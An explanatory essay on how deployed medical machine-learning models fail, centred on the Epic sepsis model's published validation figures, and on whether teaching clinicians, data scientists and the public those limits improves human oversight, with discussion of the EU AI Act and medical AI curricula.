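# Teaching clinicians, data scientists and the public the limits of machine learning so that they can oversee deployed models

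## How deployed models fail and who is meant to notice

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Hospitals use the resulting models to warn staff about patients who may be deteriorating, read scans and draft clinic notes. A deployed model is one in use on real cases, rather than still being built or tested. Deployed models make mistakes, and many plans for using them safely rely on oversight, which means that people notice when a model is wrong or unfit for use and then correct it, override it or switch it off. Educators and researchers have proposed teaching the limits of machine learning to clinicians, data scientists and the public, because people seem likely to oversee models better if they understand how models go wrong.

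### From past cases to a rule

Most medical models are trained on records of past cases that already contain the answer, such as scans filed with the eventual diagnosis. *An Introduction to AI for Clinicians* (Lee, Carter and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example small enough to check by hand. A program predicts a patient's kidney function from the blood level of a drug that damages kidneys, using seven pairs of drug level and measured kidney function. It makes a prediction for each drug level, compares it with the measured value and combines the gaps into a single number, the loss. A common choice of loss is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps. The program then adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to make the loss smaller, predicts again and repeats the process. For the predictions in the example, the mean squared error is about 51, and no single prediction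 is more than 10 units off.

Training of this kind lowers an average, which can hide large errors for some patients. At the two highest drug levels in the example, true kidney function is 65 and 55, but the model predicts 75 and 65. It therefore overestimates kidney function in the patients in most danger, and nobody could tell this from the figure of 51. The procedure also does not require the relations a model learns to make medical sense. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that links length of stay to the colour of a patient's gown or a preference in sandwiches, because intensive care has different gowns and menus from the ordinary wards.

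A model can fit its training cases too closely and pick up quirks that new patients won't share, a problem called overfitting. Developers' standard precaution is to hold some cases back from training. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common split of about 70% of the data for training, 20% for tuning and 10% for a final test. The accuracy a developer advertises often comes from a test like this.

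Testing a model on held-back cases is a weak check when those cases come from the same hospital as the training cases. Both sets share the hospital's scanners, coding habits and mix of patients, so a model that depends on any of these will pass. Basile and colleagues give the example of a model meant to detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, using data from one specialist centre. The model may pick up marks that the centre's scanner leaves on the images and still score well on the held-back cases. A better check is external validation, which tests the model on patients from another region, health system or period. Even that result can go out of date, since patients and treatments keep changing after the test.

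### The main failure modes

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a model goes wrong. Dataset shift is the failure mode that testing on held-back data is least able to reveal. It occurs when the cases a deployed model is used on differ from the data it learned from, and the model's accuracy may drop as a result. The shift can be sudden, as when a hospital installs the model in a new building with different patients, or gradual, as diagnostic criteria and treatments change. A much-studied example is the Epic sepsis model, which scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. The first version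 applied one fixed formula everywhere, so the differences in performance had to come from the patients and from how each hospital worked.

A model can also give the right answer by relying on a shortcut, a cue that accompanied the answer in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. For example, doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics once they suspect sepsis, and in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens explains that some of the Epic model's input data probably reflect that suspicion. A warning based on such data looks accurate in a retrospective test but is of little use at the bedside, because it arrives when the doctor already suspects sepsis.

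A model's overall accuracy can stay high even when it is less accurate for one group of patients, if that group is a small share of the total. Basile and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a heart-risk model trained mostly on affluent patients, which may underestimate the risk of patients from ethnic minorities. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, cites work that found GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations when only the patient's race or sex changed.

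Many models output a number that people read as a probability. A model is well calibrated if that reading is correct, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 20% turn out to have the condition. A poorly calibrated model could still rank every sicker patient above every healthier one, even if its numbers were three times too high. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the Epic model, which gives scores from 0 to 100, and noted that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. No more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold they tried, and a nurse could not know this from seeing a 60 on a screen.

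Hallucination is a failure of large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer in text, like those behind ChatGPT. The model produces a fluent but false statement in the same tone as a true one. AHRQ attributes this to training, which rewards the model for predicting the next likely word and doesn't include checking facts. The agency cites evaluations in which software that drafts clinic notes from recorded conversations introduced errors into 70% of the notes, and in which 6% of drafted replies to patients contained hallucinations. Such rates depend heavily on the product and its date, and "errors" covers more than hallucinations.

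These failures differ in where a person could see them. A doctor who was in the room and reads the note can catch a false sentence in it. Dataset shift, bad calibration and worse accuracy for one group barely show in any single case, because even a good model is sometimes wrong about a patient, but they do show in counts over hundreds or thousands of cases.

People who oversee models are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers have measured in trials with doctors. It leads to over-reliance, or following advice that is wrong. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting advice that is right, and Basile and colleagues expect it where clinicians can't see a model's reasoning. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Teaching that only made people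 more suspicious would replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

### The Epic sepsis model in numbers

Epic Systems, which sells the electronic record software that many US hospitals run on, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a hospitalisation as alerted if the score reached 6. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model produced no alert in 1,709 of them. It produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations altogether, and 6,128 of these did not involve sepsis.

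| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. From the sepsis column, it is 843 / 2,552 = 33%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true. From the alert row, it is 843 / 6,971 = 12%. At that rate, staff would have to evaluate eight alerted patients to find one with sepsis, as Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

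The 6,971 are hospitalisations with at least one alert, and one stay could produce many alerts. *Behind the mask* (Veritti, Rubinato and colleagues, 2023), a review of the ethics of AI in eye medicine, gives the figure as a count of alerts, which makes the model's individual alerts look better studied than they were.

Without the model, a clinician could have estimated a patient's risk of sepsis from the overall rate, which was 6.6% of hospitalisations. An alert raised that estimate to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it to 5.4%. Neither change is very informative, and the second is riskier because someone inclined to trust the model could take the absence of an alert as reassurance. Many of the alerts were also redundant. Only 183 of the 843 correct cases involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so about one alerted hospitalisation in 38 offered a chance to improve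 on what the doctors were already doing.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a hospital ran the same model on wards where 2% of patients develop sepsis, and its sensitivity and its 17% rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis stayed the same. Of 10,000 patients, 200 would have sepsis, and about 66 of them would trigger an alert. About 1,670 of the 9,800 patients without sepsis would also trigger one. The positive predictive value would fall to roughly 4%.

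Epic's information sheet reported better performance, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with the 0.63 that the Michigan team found. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. Singh attributes the gap to Epic and the Michigan team using different targets. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition.

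Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had set the alert threshold low, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. The objection is partly fair, because a higher threshold would probably have raised the 12%. But it would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%, and it could not have changed the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. Dutta and colleagues summarise a later test that examined the shortcut directly by keeping only the predictions made before doctors began treatment. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than a coin toss.

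Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system tunes on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, which is better than before, but most alerts were still false. The threshold needed to reach this sensitivity was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a clinician who moved between the two would have to relearn what the score meant.

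That study's results may be circular, because the new alerts were live and may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians during 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Boston. The model's AUROC was still high, from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. It stayed high when they dropped predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics, at least under the definition used to train the model, so the shortcut seems largely fixed. However, it fell to 0.75 when they dropped predictions made after the first lactate test, another sign that doctors suspect sepsis. The model was weakest in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and patients are harder to tell apart.

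The new version's measured performance also depends on which scores are counted. Most studies use each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but staff see the scores one at a time. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 by the usual method and 0.62 when every prediction counted separately, with positive predictive values of 14.5% and 4%. Wong and colleagues saw a smaller drop in their 2026 data, to between 0.72 and 0.83, so the size of the effect is unsettled. According to Epic, 95 organisations were using the new model in August 2025 and more than 100 were still running the original.

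### Three different jobs

Clinicians deal with one output at a time. When an alert appears, a doctor or nurse decides whether to act on it, look further or dismiss it. Unlike the model, they can see the patient, and Wong and colleagues suggest that team huddles or a quick screen by a bedside nurse can separate true alerts from false ones. But clinicians don't have the table above. A doctor who dismisses seven alerts in a row can't tell whether the model is broken or is performing as its makers expect, and when the model misses a case, no alert appears, so she doesn't recognize it as the model's error. She is still likely to be liable, according to Veritti and colleagues, if she follows a wrong recommendation and harms a patient.

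Data scientists, whether they work for the developer or the hospital, are the ones who can fill in the table. They should test the model on local patients before anyone relies on it, choose the threshold, compare accuracy across groups, and keep measuring after launch in case the patients or the model's inputs change. This kind of work established the Epic model's weakness at Michigan. Singh, who chaired a committee overseeing the health system's use of machine learning, found that the health system had licensed a sepsis model that nobody independent had validated. Wong and colleagues observed in 2026 that health systems commonly install such tools with no internal validation. The numbers are not enough by themselves, because recognising the shortcut takes the clinical knowledge that an antibiotic order is a sign of a doctor's suspicion.

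Members of the public can't override an alert or audit a model, but they can question a decision about themselves, ask for a person to review it, or contest the outcome. To do any of these, they first need to know that a model was involved. If a patient in one of the 1,709 hospitalisations with sepsis and no alert was treated late, she might ask why. But unless someone tells her that a program was scoring her every 15 minutes, she won't think to ask whether the staff were waiting for an alert.

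## Whether knowledge makes oversight possible: the argument, the law and the objections

The case for teaching people how models fail depends on an argument with several steps, some much safer than others. In full, it runs:

1. Deployed models make mistakes that a person could notice.
2. People miss many of these mistakes because they don't know how models go wrong.
3. Teaching can give people this knowledge.
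4. People who have the knowledge will notice more mistakes, and will then correct the output, override it or stop the model.

If all of this is true, teaching people how models fail will improve oversight.

The first step is only partly true of clinicians, since some failure modes are hard to see in single cases. Tests before and after a course can settle whether it passes on the knowledge. The doubtful steps are the explanation of why people miss mistakes and the prediction of what they will do once they know more.

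Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that even skilled professionals accept wrong LLM outputs when they know too little about where the systems tend to fail, or when they lack the time or resources to check. One of their examples is a group of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that an LLM had invented. The lawyers surely knew how to look up a case, but they may not have known that an LLM can invent one, or they may have been in a hurry. A course on the limits of LLMs would have helped only with the first problem.

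The prediction about behaviour is even weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as an action rather than a feeling or attitude. Their example is a programmer who accepts insecure code from an LLM despite having the expertise to do otherwise. If cases like this are common, someone could pass every test of knowledge and still oversee a model no better than before.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

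Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what people need, besides knowledge, to reduce the risks of a system they oversee. On their definition, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They defend this definition by argument, which can show in principle that knowledge isn't enough, but not how often hospitals fail to provide the rest.

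Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or her workplace ignores whatever she does. Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would lead to. Self-control means that she can choose a course of action and follow it through, which takes attention as well as freedom. The paper's example of a failure is watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk and makes the effort to do so. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

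Teaching affects epistemic access most directly. Sterz and colleagues think that training could in principle help with every condition, which is right in a limited sense. For a nurse who receives sepsis alerts, the work might divide as follows.

| Condition | What teaching can add | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Practice in overriding an alert and raising a concern | A working override, and colleagues who respond |
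| Epistemic access | How models fail and what a score means | The model's local accuracy, and time to examine the patient |
| Self-control | Recognising one's own lapses of attention | Rest, enough staff and a manageable number of alerts |
| Fitting intentions | A clear idea of what the job requires | Incentives that don't punish a justified override |

Teaching can only partly satisfy even the knowledge condition, because epistemic access is knowledge of the particular situation. A nurse can learn on a course that some models are badly calibrated, but she won't know whether a score of 60 is too high on her ward unless somebody has checked the model's calibration there and told her the result.

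An overseer may not have time to use what she knows. As Sterz and colleagues point out, someone with a few seconds to react to a warning may not be able to work out what is happening, and if the override is available for only a split second, she may not manage to press it. A course is even less able to give her the authority to act. A nurse who rightly suspects that the model has missed a case of sepsis still needs a doctor to come and look, and the doctor's willingness to come depends on the hospital's rules and habits.

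Motive is harder to classify because teaching can tell people why oversight matters, but the way an employer sets up the job can weaken their motivation. A doctor who uses a model to make decisions is also expected to oversee it, and Sterz and colleagues warn that the two roles can conflict. They also suggest that making overseers justify their decisions could make them more attentive, but that those who have to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand because they can't explain what is wrong with it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on the psychology of work, recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy to keep overseers attentive and willing, and both depend on whoever designs the job.

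### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union has made parts of the argument for education into legal duties. Its AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, such as hospitals, which use them. Article 4 originally required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI systems for them. They had to consider what these people already knew and on whom they would use the system. The duty covered every kind of AI system.

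Articles 14 and 26 apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

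Sterz and colleagues found that these provisions match their own conditions fairly well. The powers to override and stop a system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding correspond to epistemic access. Little in the Act corresponds directly to their condition on intentions, although its fines give organisations a reason to comply. They found it odd that Article 14 singles out automation bias when exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can do as much damage.

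They also noticed that Article 14 covers understanding a system's output but doesn't mention its input. This omission matters because a nurse using the first Epic sepsis model could have interpreted its score exactly as the manufacturer intended without realising that some of the inputs probably reflected doctors' own suspicions.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that providers have to enable awareness of automation bias. This requires little of them, since a paragraph in the manual might be enough. The duty seems to be based on the assumption that people who are aware of the bias are less prone to it, but whether they are is a separate question.

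The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, the proposal of November 2025 would have replaced the mandatory duty in Article 4. The final text keeps a duty but weakens it. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

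Article 4 now specifies an effort, where it previously specified a vague result. A hospital that gave its staff an online module and never checked whether anyone had learned from it would have a better defence now than before. The legislators said they changed the wording because of the burden on organisations, especially small ones. They still called AI literacy crucial but cited no evidence about whether it improves oversight. Neither version requires anyone to find out whether trained staff catch more of a model's errors.

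The omnibus postponed the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 without changing them. They will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification and the administration of justice, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, including medical devices that need approval from an outside body, the date is now 2 August 2028. Article 4 has applied since February 2025, so the AI Act already requires a hospital to support its staff's learning, but does not yet require it to give anyone the authority to act on what they have learned.

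Two other changes could narrow the oversight duties further:

- The Commission can limit the requirements of Article 14 for products such as medical devices, where the product's own legislation protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This power doesn't extend to Article 26, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers with real authority.
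- High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. New copies of the same model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption for older systems fits poorly with the way models fail, because dataset shift can make a model less accurate even if its design hasn't changed since the hospital installed it.

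### Attention, ability and blame

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey trace automation bias to attention, which would make ignorance a minor cause. Sterz and colleagues draw on their work to explain why the bias is most likely with reliable systems. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to attend to other things. If nothing bad happens for a while, the overseer may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". An expert clinician would be at risk as well as a novice, because she too has other work to do, and teaching her about automation bias doesn't reduce her workload.

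This is a serious problem for teaching by lecture, but less so for teaching by practice. Sterz and colleagues cite an experimental study, which Manzey himself co-wrote, as evidence that people can get better at spotting a system's errors if they encounter some in training. Someone who has seen the system fail has a reason to keep checking it. The other replies propose changing how the work is designed. A hospital can show clinicians a model's output only after they have reached their own view, or make them think about the case for a while before they decide. Sterz and colleagues report that enforced thinking time partly counters people's tendency to follow the machine's answer, though it also makes them less willing to accept the system. If attention is the cause, such changes should help even people who have had no teaching.

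Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects more broadly. He analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and argues that people cannot perform the oversight such policies require. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the case, there is little evidence that people and systems together reliably decide better than either would alone. People accept wrong outputs, and they also override accurate ones because they trust themselves too much or the system too little. Training has had inconsistent effects. Requiring oversight may then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a given system before anyone relies on them to do it.

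A related criticism is that developers often build a system because they expect it to decide better than human experts, who then have to supervise it. Sterz and colleagues note that this is typical in some areas of medical diagnosis. But an overseer can be useful without being more accurate than the model across all patients, as long as she can recognise some of the cases in which it is wrong. A doctor may do so because she has seen something at the bedside that was never entered in the record.

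Sterz and colleagues reply to Green that the evidence is mixed. They cite studies in which people did identify a system's errors, and work on a method called conformal prediction. With this method, the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. A person chooses if the set has several answers, and a single answer stands. Restricting people's choices in this way made the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. So Green's objection can't be true of people in general. But the conformal method improves decisions by changing what people have to decide, so it doesn't show that teaching would have been enough. Green wants evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it, and it seems right to ask the same of courses.

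Another objection is about who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Clinicians could plausibly end up in this position, since they may be liable for following a system's wrong recommendation.

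Teaching clinicians the limits of a model could make them easier to blame without making patients any safer. Suppose a hospital teaches its nurses how a sepsis model can fail but gives them no power to change its threshold and no extra time to check its alerts. After a missed case, the hospital can point to the attendance list and say that the nurse had been warned.

Sterz and colleagues offer a partial answer. They hold that people are morally responsible for something only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it, so a nurse who knew about a risk but could do nothing about it would not be responsible for the outcome. On their account, several parties can share responsibility, which could include the hospital. But they define who deserves blame, and Elish's point is that people are often blamed when they don't deserve it. Sterz and colleagues also warn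 against treating their definition as a guide to legal responsibility.

In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experimental study of responsibility in human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The study covered only how participants judged themselves, so it doesn't show whether others would have blamed them. It suggests that people's sense of knowing what is going on depends partly on having something to decide, which is a reason to give them authority along with the teaching, as Article 26 will eventually require.

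### A hypothetical overseer and 500 outputs

Even an overseer with authority, time and good intentions can make things worse. In a hypothetical example, a model produces 500 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and an overseer reviews them all. She catches 6 of the 10 errors but also overrides 5% of the 490 correct outputs, or about 25. If each of these overrides replaces a right answer with a wrong one, there are now about 29 errors (4 missed and 25 new), compared with 10 if nobody had checked.

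Even if she caught all 10 errors, she would introduce about 25 new ones if she still overrode 5% of the correct outputs. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so she must be 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one just to keep the total number of errors from rising. She is now only 12 times as likely (60% against 5%).

A course might make her more suspicious of every output, so that she catches 9 errors and overrides 10% of the correct outputs. Or it might teach her to tell right outputs from wrong ones, so that she catches 8 errors and overrides 1% of the correct outputs.

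| Overseer | Errors caught, of 10 | Correct outputs overridden, of 490 | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Before the course | 6 | 25 | 29 |
| More suspicious | 9 | 49 | 50 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 8 | 5 | 7 |

A course on failure modes could plausibly make overseers too suspicious. Ibrahim and colleagues list past errors among the reasons people come to distrust machines and ignore good advice, and a course on how models fail consists largely of examples of errors. Some teaching materials do cover this danger. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for training British civil servants, lists distrust of automation as a bias alongside over-reliance.

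The example treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Missing a case of sepsis is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test. If each model error did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong override, the overseer would do more good than harm even before the course. Some overrides also lead only to a second look, which takes time but doesn't produce a wrong answer.

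The result also depends on how good the model is. If it were wrong in 100 cases out of 500, the same overseer, with the same rates, would catch 60 errors and create 20, reducing the total from 100 to 60. She therefore reduces errors when the model is poor but adds to them when it is good. Better models are also harder to oversee because people are most tempted to stop paying attention when a model is reliable.

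Changing her task could help as much as teaching her. Sterz and colleagues suggest tools that select which outputs a person should review. Suppose such a tool passes her 50 of the 500 outputs, including 8 of the 10 errors. At her original rates, she would catch about 5 of the 8 and wrongly override about 2 of the 42 correct outputs. Counting the wrong overrides, about 7 errors would remain, the same as after the successful course.

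Researchers testing a course should therefore show people correct outputs as well as wrong ones. On wrong outputs alone, the suspicious overseer would score 9 out of 10 and the better one 8, even though the suspicious overseer left 50 errors behind and the better one left 7.

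## What medical educators propose to teach

To improve oversight, a course has to teach people to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Several groups of medical educators have written down what they think such a course should contain. Their documents are expert opinion, so they can be evidence that many teachers value a skill, but not that students learn it or that anyone then catches more errors. The weight each document deserves depends partly on how the group reached agreement.

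### Competencies, objectives and tiers

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) planned the most elaborate procedure. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, a volunteer advisory committee guided the project, and the AAMC selected a working group from people who had nominated themselves. The group would review the literature and draft competencies by consensus. The AAMC would then collect comments through focus groups and a modified Delphi process, in which experts typically rate proposals over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before each new round. The AAMC set a target of autumn 2026 for the final report, which would cover students, doctors in specialist training and practising doctors.

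This procedure gives many people a chance to object, although people who volunteer for an AI working group may be more enthusiastic about AI than most teachers. The AAMC wants doctors to be able to "effectively use, evaluate, and collaborate around AI technologies" with colleagues, including data scientists. Evaluating a tool could include noticing a wrong output, but the project's stated aims don't cover what a doctor should do next.

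The International AI in Medicine Education Working Group's *Global Framework for an AI Curriculum in Medicine* (2025) is more specific, with seven parts and 24 learning objectives. Several of the group's members come from T-CAIREM, an AI centre at the University of Toronto, including its education lead. The others include doctors, data scientists and managers from universities and hospitals in several countries. The group reports no vote or Delphi process of its own, so the framework represents what its members were willing to publish together.

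Part 4 of the working group's framework covers what happens after a hospital starts using a model. One of its objectives is that learners should "design and apply strategies for real-world testing, post-deployment monitoring, and continuous evaluation". Such monitoring can reveal dataset shift. The group intends the framework for health professionals at every level, but a ward nurse doesn't have the data to monitor a model. The objective suits a doctor who sits on the committee that chooses and reviews a hospital's models.

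Other parts of the framework cover how to handle a single wrong output. Learners should be able to evaluate a tool's errors, including hallucinations, while maintaining their own clinical judgement. They should practise resolving disagreements between a model's output and a clinician's instinct, and know how to report an adverse event. Reports are useful because data scientists who collect many of them may find a pattern. None of the 24 objectives mentions overriding or stopping a model.

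*AI education for clinicians* (Schubert, Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2025) divides medical expertise in AI into three tiers. It is a viewpoint by five authors, who offer the tiers as a structure for others to adapt or disagree with. The last column of the table is an inference from their definitions.

| Tier | What the clinician can do | What follows when a model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Use the AI tools in her own workplace | She may not notice, because assessing outputs belongs to the next tier |
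| Proficient | Assess the usefulness, outputs and ethics of a tool | She can question the output, and whether the tool is fit for her patients |
| Expert | Combine clinical expertise with a deep technical understanding | She can help find the cause and improve the model |

Schubert and colleagues believe that basic skills would be enough for most clinicians to use AI in daily practice, but they would prefer everyone who uses it to be proficient. The higher standard matters more for oversight, because if all of a hospital's clinicians had only basic skills, they could operate its models but nobody at the bedside would be trained to judge the results. If the EU's AI Act eventually requires hospitals to assign oversight to competent people, proficiency looks like the lowest level that would meet the requirement.

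They also recommend that hospitals train clinicians on the particular tools they use, when staff join and when a new tool arrives. These sessions are a good time to tell a nurse how accurate a sepsis model has been on her own wards, since she could not have learned that in school.

### A conversation about a wrong output

Learning objectives don't specify how a senior doctor should respond when a student brings an answer from an LLM. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) address this in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios. They think doubt about an AI recommendation is similar to the doubt any clinician feels about an unfamiliar case, and that both call for switching from routine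 to slower problem-solving, in which the clinician states her assumptions and looks for gaps in her knowledge.

Medical educators propose a method called DEFT-AI. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* lists its steps as diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement. OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, calls the first step "discussion", but this matters little in practice if the supervisor begins by discussing the trainee's diagnosis.

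A hypothetical case shows how the steps could work. A student sees a woman with a red, warm, swollen calf and describes it to an LLM. The LLM answers that the woman has cellulitis, a skin infection, and needs antibiotics, and it cites a guideline as advising against a scan. In fact she has a clot in a deep vein, which could travel to her lungs and kill her. The supervisor might proceed like this:

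1. **Diagnosis.** She asks what the student thought before he consulted the LLM, and what he typed. He had no diagnosis of his own, and he left out that the patient had a knee operation two weeks earlier.
2. **Evidence.** She asks which findings support an infection and which count against it. The patient has no fever and no break in the skin. The supervisor then asks the student to open the guideline, and he finds that it contains no such advice.
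3. **Feedback.** She tells him that he examined the leg well, but that he accepted an explanation because it fitted the few facts he had supplied.
4. **Teaching.** She explains that recent surgery makes a clot more likely, so this patient needs a scan. She adds that an LLM may give a confident answer without asking for the fact that would change it.
5. **Recommendation.** Next time, he should write down his own list of possible diagnoses first, give the LLM the full history, and open any reference that he intends to rely on.

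The supervisor finds out what went wrong by starting with the student's reasoning. If she had just told him that the patient had a clot, he would have learned the diagnosis, but she wouldn't have discovered that he had left out the operation. The final advice is also more useful than a general warning to be careful with AI.

The method fails if the supervisor doesn't notice the error. If she had also overlooked the operation, she might have approved the antibiotics, and the conversation would not have happened. Abdulnour and colleagues acknowledge that AI output can leave even experienced clinicians uncertain. The method also takes time on a busy ward and depends on trainees admitting that they used an LLM. It would help if supervisors had the same conversation about some correct outputs, so that trainees don't treat the question "what did you type?" as a sign that the answer was wrong.

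In WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025), Abdulnour described a case of his own in which the AI was right. A test on an intensive care patient pointed to streptococcal pneumonia, and his team was ready to switch to a narrower antibiotic. Abdulnour remembered that the patient had had the same result a few months before, and wondered whether the test was detecting the old infection. He asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature, and got the answer, with sources, that the result could be a false positive. He read the whole answer, looked at the references and kept the patient on the broader antibiotics. The patient improved, and later tests confirmed the answer.

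The tool was useful because Abdulnour already had a good question. A trainee who didn't know about the earlier infection would have had no reason to ask it. Abdulnour also checked the answer even though it agreed with what he suspected, which is when people are probably least inclined to check.

### Supervisory reasoning and calibrated trust

In a *JAMA* article dated 14 October 2026, Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter describe a skill they call "supervisory reasoning". Politis' *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αλλάζει την Ιατρική* summarises it in Greek as the ability to evaluate an AI system's diagnosis or treatment independently, recognise possible inaccuracies, and decide whether to accept the suggestion, modify it or look for more clinical information. This is their opinion, but it describes what to do about a wrong output more directly than the curriculum documents do. If a sepsis model raises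 no alert for a patient who looks ill, for example, the doctor would examine him and order tests rather than wait for one.

Supervisory reasoning depends on two other skills, calibrated trust and metacognition. Calibrated trust means adjusting how much one relies on AI to the tool, the clinical use and the seriousness of a mistake. A doctor might skim an appointment letter drafted by an LLM but check a drug dose from the same LLM against a reference. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking. For example, a doctor might notice that she stopped considering other diagnoses as soon as the model offered one. Burk-Rafel and Wachter want to reduce both uncritical acceptance and unjustified rejection, which is essentially the goal of appropriate reliance.

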